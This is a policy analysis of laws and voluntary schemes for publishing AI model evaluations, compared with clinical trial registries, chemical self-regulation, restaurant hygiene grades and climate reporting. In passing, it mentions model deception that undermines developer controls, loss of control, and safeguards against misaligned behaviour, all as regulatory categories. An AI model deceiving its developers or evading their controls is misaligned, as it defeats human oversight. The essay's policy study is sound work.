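| Who is covered | Anyone who chooses to use them | Companies that choose to write one | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties from 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
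| Content | Details of each test | Thresholds and planned safeguards | Rigorous evaluations of four main risks | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | As in California, but with a detailed framework |
| Audience | The public, with secrets going to trusted bodies | The public | Mostly the AI Office | The public, and the state for internal use | The public, and the state for internal use |
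| Checking | Readers can check for missing items | The company, sometimes with outsiders it invites | Outside evaluators for most new models, and the AI Office | The attorney general, with no compulsory audit | The attorney general and a new state office, with no compulsory audit |
| Maximum penalty | None | Loss of reputation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
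| Revision | Whenever the writers choose | Whenever the company chooses | The Code can change without a change to the Act | By the legislature, with a yearly review of definitions | The state office can write new rules |

The reporting standards call for the most detail about a test but have no enforcement mechanism. The American laws are enforceable but require little detail. The Code calls for rigour and is backed by the AI Act, but most of the information produced under it is confidential.

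### When a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

A company can choose whether to publish a claim about its model, but any claim it publishes has to be honest. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which are statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decisions. The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no law required.

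If our developer published the 83% and said its model "performed strongly across all our science evaluations", when the model had done badly on six other tests, the FTC could call that deceptive. If it published the 83% alone, the case would be much harder, because the figure is true and no one told customers it was the only test. The law works better against false claims than against selective reporting, which is more common in model reports.

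The clearest example of this power being used on AI companies came in 2026. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and might lead it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that a company did something wrong.

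Subpoenas let the FTC compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which most outside evaluators can't do. But for a first offence, the agency usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and fines follow only if the company breaks it.

California and New York go further by making a large developer's own framework binding. Under California's SB 53, a company that publishes a threshold and then ignores it can face a penalty even if nobody was misled. The company still decides what its framework promises, and it can weaken those promises as long as it gives its reasons. Anthropic did this in February 2026, after the law took effect, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

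A binding framework also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments. An attorney general could prove that a company failed to pause at a stated test score much more easily than that it failed to give a pause "consideration", the word Anthropic now uses.

### Have the laws changed what companies publish?

It is too early to say with confidence, and no one has compared reports from before and after the laws using the same checklist.

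The EU's training summaries provide the clearest evidence so far. The duty to publish them applied for a year before anyone could enforce it, and at the end of that year more than 30 companies had not published theirs. This suggests that a legal duty without enforcement is not much stronger than a promise. A count of summaries in 2027 would show whether enforcement, through the AI Office's requests, makes a difference.

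The evidence on frameworks is less clear. The Future of Life Institute said companies had updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But the large American developers in its index had all published frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the reason those frameworks exist.

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within weeks. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy. The dispute was about how to interpret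 OpenAI's own framework, and clearer wording would have settled it.

Incident reporting rules are also limited. California counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It counts deception by a model if the deception undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, the incident might not count under either rule. The EU's Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, not the public, within five days.

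### The case for compulsory disclosure

The strongest argument for disclosure laws is that developers that disclose voluntarily are not a representative group, as the uneven response to the Seoul commitments showed. California's legislature made the same point in SB 53, which acknowledged that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but found that not all of them provided "consistent and sufficient" reporting.

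A law can also rule out innocent explanations for a missing result. If every developer must run the same test and report the result, failing to report it is a violation. Current American laws don't do this, because none specifies a test. SB 53 requires a company to summarise the assessments it carries out under its own framework, so a company whose framework requires few assessments has little to summarise.

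SB 53 has a similar gap on comparability. It declares a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" but sets no standard format. Two companies could comply with reports that a buyer can't compare, like those OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced for the same virology test in 2025. The simplest remedy would be for a regulator to adopt an existing checklist such as STREAM. New York's office might be able to do so under its power to consider further publication requirements.

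The size of a legal penalty matters as much as its existence when a company is deciding whether to publish a result it expects to be bad. In a hypothetical case where publishing would cost the company $20 million in lost sales, a $1 million fine would not be enough to make it publish, even if it were sure of getting caught, unless the violation also damaged its reputation. If the company had $10 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, which would make publishing the less expensive choice if the chance of getting caught were above about 7%.

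### The case against, and some replies

Opponents of disclosure laws worry that lawmakers will set rules before anyone knows how to measure the risks. NIST declined to recommend particular test methods in its planned testing standard for much the same reason. For example, as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, more of those models will fall below the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A law written around today's benchmarks would become outdated even faster.

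Lawmakers usually put the principle in the law and leave the details to something easier to change. The EU uses a code of practice for this, and New York uses an agency with rule-making powers. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Flexibility can also leave companies unsure what to prepare for, as it did when EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, a delay noted by Help Net Security.

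A disclosure law might also lead companies to publish only what it requires. A company that now publishes a 200-page system card might decide that a two-page summary is enough once its lawyers have confirmed what the law requires. SB 53 reduces this risk a little by letting companies include the required disclosures in a longer document, such as a system card. But the law doesn't stop a company from shortening its system card, so preventing that would still depend on pressure from customers and researchers.

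Liability may also make reports harder to read. A scientist might write that a model "probably can't" help a novice make a weapon, and explain the doubts. A lawyer might replace this with a sentence that is safer in court but less informative. The good-faith exemption should protect an honest scientist who turns out to be wrong, but it may not reassure a lawyer who has to consider the cost of proving good faith. Dropping the ban on misleading statements would be a poor solution, because the ban is one of the few provisions that directly protect readers.

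Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state requirements weigh most heavily on smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave a state (reported in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reasonable point about state AI laws in general, but it applies much less to state frontier AI laws, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's threshold is lower and has no revenue test, so its rules are more likely to burden smaller developers.

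The chief economist of the CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so it is almost useless for estimating the cost of publishing evaluations.

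### Federal bills and pre-emption

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring AI developers to publish evaluations. Much of the debate in Washington is about whether federal law should override, or pre-empt, state laws such as SB 53.

Attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The White House then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC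 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. SB 53 therefore remains in force unless a court rules against it.

The White House has also pressured individual states. In February 2026 it told a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on AI transparency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

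The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It grew out of a June draft that would have barred certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

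On disclosure, the July bill asks for more than SB 53 does. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer:

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | At least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, and revenue above $50 million | Also publish and follow a framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted audit report |
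| Very large | At least $10 billion spent on AI development, and revenue above $5 billion | Also hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that withheld a report for a year could owe $365 million. Companies would also have to hire a verifier and could not deny it access to their records, which would address a weakness of today's outside evaluations.

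In exchange, the July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this version targets. States could still protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and regulate companies that use AI.

That part of the bill is changing. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor pre-emption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without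 him. The full text was not public at the end of November.

A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would require a company to file a federal report and possibly several stricter state ones, which is the outcome the industry hoped to avoid. It would also require a way to decide which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is easy to compare with another deadline, but a detailed framework is much harder to compare with a yearly audit.

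Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a bill that overrides stronger state laws less likely. It does not guarantee that any bill will pass, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto.

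## What happened when other industries relied on voluntary disclosure?

Medicine, chemicals, restaurants and finance have each tried voluntary disclosure, compulsory disclosure or both, though nobody has run a controlled comparison of the two for AI evaluations. Voluntary schemes had the most effect when outsiders could easily see who had disclosed and someone other than the company had done the measuring. Legal requirements produced disclosure from organisations that would otherwise have stayed silent, but many clinical trial sponsors ignored a requirement that regulators did not enforce.

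### Clinical trials that name their goal in advance

A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If the drug does nothing, each outcome still has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data can therefore often report a success, much as our developer could run seven science tests and announce the best.

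Registration makes this harder because researchers state the primary outcome in a public registry before the trial. The main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and within a few years many leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, and two (8%) reported a significant benefit.

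Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their researchers had been free to promote that result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, almost the same share as in the earlier trials. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials faced tougher comparisons, and found that about 60% of trials in both periods had tested the treatment against a placebo.

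The main objection is that other things changed at the same time as registration, so the study can't isolate its effect. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute took a larger part in running the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not let them infer a cause.

Their list also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Some of the researchers may therefore have registered their main outcome partway through the trial, which is a weaker safeguard than registering it at the start.

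### A legal duty without enforcement

Registration shows what researchers planned to measure, but it doesn't make them publish what they found. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results in the registry within a year of last measuring the main outcome. A rule clarifying which trials the law covered took effect only in 2017. It allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, so a sponsor a year late could in theory owe over $3.6 million.

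DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials that were due to report results by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of these trials and at any time for 64%. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

Sponsors running many trials reported on time far more often than small ones, probably because they had staff and routines for it. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31% reported on time. DeVito and colleagues blame the lack of enforcement. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until 2021.

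The study counts only results in the registry, so it misses those published elsewhere, and it has no comparison group of similar trials outside the law. Thirty British universities with trials in the US registry provide a rough comparison. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, about 90% of their overdue trials had no results there in October 2020. The law appeared to require results for only four of those 1,468 trials.

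The gap between 10% and 64% probably overstates the law's effect, because universities tend to report less than companies, and British researchers may use other registries. But it suggests that even a poorly enforced law does more than a recommendation. The World Health Organization's voluntary guidance calls for results within a year, and only 1.6% of the British trials followed its best practice.

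*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, published in December 2025, followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, not all of them covered by the law. Researchers had registered 64% in advance and posted results in the registry for 46%. Within five years, they had reported results somewhere for 81%, mostly in journals.

These counts are possible only because the registry lists trials whose results are missing. AI evaluations have no such list, so nobody can calculate what share of its tests a developer has published.

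### Chemical companies without a referee

In October 1989 the main US chemical trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

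The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the form, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

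*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members across 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. It used the emissions that US law requires factories to report, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size and type.

Companies that joined the voluntary scheme already polluted more than their peers, and they improved no faster after joining. After 1990, non-members sped up their yearly emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points and members by about two. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two reasons such schemes fail: poor performers may join for the reputation, and members may then put in less effort because nobody checks.

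The evidence that members did worse than their peers is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. The study's models explained only a small part of the variation in emissions. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look higher. The study provides little evidence about the programme's other aims, such as preventing accidents.

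King and Lenox contrast this with nuclear power, where an industry institute inspects plants. The institute has twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. Responding to the study in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping to improve the programme.

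King and Lenox needed compulsory emissions data to do their study. The companies' own progress forms would have made the programme look as if it was going well. Research on AI companies' voluntary commitments relies mostly on documents the companies wrote, so it is closer to a study based on progress forms.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County approved hygiene grade cards in December 1997, a month after a television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Starting in January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a card with an A (90 to 100 points), a B (80 to 89) or a C (70 to 79). Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately. In the others, display was voluntary until the city adopted the requirement, and most did so within the year.

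Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* uses this staggered start, with inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants, to estimate the effects of voluntary and mandatory display separately.

| Change after the cards arrived | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | Up 4.4 points (5.3%) | Up 3.3 points (3.9%) |
| Revenue with an A | Up 5.7% | Up 3.3% |
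| Revenue with a B | Up 0.7% | Not reliably different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | Down 1% | Not reliably different from an A |

Voluntary display produced about three-quarters of the improvement in scores, close to what economic models of disclosure predict. But restaurants in the voluntary cities probably expected display to become mandatory soon and may have cleaned up in preparation, so Jin and Leslie decline to treat the result as strong evidence for voluntary disclosure.

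The revenue figures show a weakness of voluntary display, which is that a restaurant with a B could hide its card without losing revenue. News coverage had stressed that restaurants must post their cards, so customers who saw no card probably assumed that an inspector had not yet visited.

After the cards were introduced, scores bunched at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking small faults. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), another study of the Los Angeles grades, warns that minor details of a disclosure policy can lead regulators to serve the businesses they regulate.

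Jin and Leslie's best-known result was that the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, and officials and commentators in other cities cited it when they debated similar schemes. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that the longer data did not support the result. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced, and admissions fell as it faded. They also found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

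### Who stays silent when display is optional

Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary restaurant grades in 2011. A restaurant must decide before the inspection starts whether to receive a grade and have it posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that restaurants agreed in only 58% of about 65,000 routine inspections. Of those that declined, 49% would have earned an A.

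The cleanest A-grade restaurants were less likely to take part than those with a few faults. Bederson and colleagues think that well-regarded restaurants stay silent to set themselves apart from those that seem eager to prove something. The reason could be simpler, such as the manager being out when the inspector arrived. Staying silent also hid little, because the county published every fault online. Still, a reader who treated every missing grade as a bad one would often have been wrong.

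In England, not displaying a food hygiene rating is much better evidence of a poor result. Food businesses there receive a rating from 0 to 5 and may choose whether to display it. Wales has required display since 2013 and Northern Ireland since 2016. Auditors for the Food Standards Agency visited 1,336 businesses in late 2025 and found ratings on display at 70% in England, 92% in Northern Ireland and 95% in Wales.

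English businesses displayed good ratings far more often than bad ones:

| Rating | Share of English businesses displaying it |
|---|---|
| 5 (very good) | 81% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 of 20 businesses |

In Wales and Northern Ireland, businesses with low and high ratings displayed them at similar rates. In Wales, 16 of the 19 businesses rated 0 to 2 displayed theirs. England, Wales and Northern Ireland have different mixes of businesses, and the Food Standards Agency warned in its 2015 audit against comparing them directly, but the pattern within England does not depend on that comparison.

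The agency also sent auditors to 413 English businesses that it had rated 0 to 2. They found 71 with a sticker, only one of which was valid. Most of the others seemed to show a rating from an earlier inspection. In a separate telephone survey, 86% of English businesses said they displayed their rating, 16 percentage points more than the auditors saw. AI companies may similarly overstate their own practices when they fill in questionnaires about them.

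### Climate reporting: from recommendation to law

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) shows how a voluntary disclosure format can become a legal requirement. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set up the task force in 2015 because investors could not compare companies' exposure to climate change. In 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

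The Task Force used AI to search the reports of more than 1,300 large companies. Its 2023 status report found that 58% had made at least five of the 11 disclosures for the 2022 financial year, up from 18% for 2020. Only 4% had made all 11. Companies were least likely to explain how resilient their strategy would be under different amounts of warming, which is among the most useful disclosures for investors and the hardest to produce.

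Governments then turned the recommendations into rules. New Zealand passed a law in 2021. Britain told its largest listed companies to comply or explain why not, then extended the duty by law to other large companies from April 2022. Switzerland followed in 2024. The International Sustainability Standards Board built the recommendations into its climate standard, which other countries can adopt.

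These laws make the voluntary period hard to judge, because disclosure rose fastest when companies could see that rules were coming, as with the Los Angeles restaurants. The Task Force's count also measures only whether a report covered a subject, so a vague paragraph could be credited the same as a careful estimate.

The format carried over well into law. By the time governments legislated, thousands of companies and investors had already worked with the 11 disclosures, so lawmakers did not have to invent their own. STREAM or NIST's documentation template could likewise become a basis for AI legislation if enough developers used it first.

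### Where AI evaluations differ

The table sets AI model reports beside the other schemes.

| Scheme | Common format | What outsiders can see | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registry | Yes | Which trials have no results | Anyone can count them | Rejection by journals, and fines that the FDA was slow to pursue |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Codes without targets | Membership | The company itself | Expulsion, never used |
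| Los Angeles grade cards | Yes | A letter in the window | County inspectors | Lost customers |
| TCFD before the laws | Yes | Reports of varying detail | Mostly nobody | None |
| AI model reports | Several competing drafts | Results that the developer selects | Mostly testers the developer invites | Legal fines, but rarely for missing test details |

A grade card for AI models would be difficult to design because evaluators have not settled how to measure what matters. A Los Angeles restaurant inspector deducts five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, but AI evaluators have no agreed list of faults. Even measuring pollution took some judgement. King and Lenox's toxicity weights correlated only weakly with an alternative scale, although both gave the same findings. If a score of 90% earned a model an A, a developer whose model scored 89% would have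 a strong incentive to try another prompt.

Registration does not need agreed methods, since each developer could register whatever test it planned to run. But cheating is easier on an AI test than on a drug trial. A heart trial takes years and involves hundreds of staff and patients, so researchers can't easily run it in secret and register it afterwards. Our developer could run its 100 questions in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the test.

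AI evaluation results also go out of date much faster than drug trial results. A drug is the same substance ten years after its trial, but developers may update a model within weeks or change its safeguards without renaming it. Under a one-year deadline like the one for trials, developers would often have replaced the model before its results were due. Disclosure at release avoids that problem, but each later version needs its own results, or customers will be relying on results for an older one.

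Publishing a kitchen's faults or a drug's side effects doesn't help anyone do harm, but publishing the most sensitive details of AI tests could. The chemical industry's security programme is a closer precedent, because a plant can't safely publish the gaps in its defences. The industry chose third-party verification for that programme.
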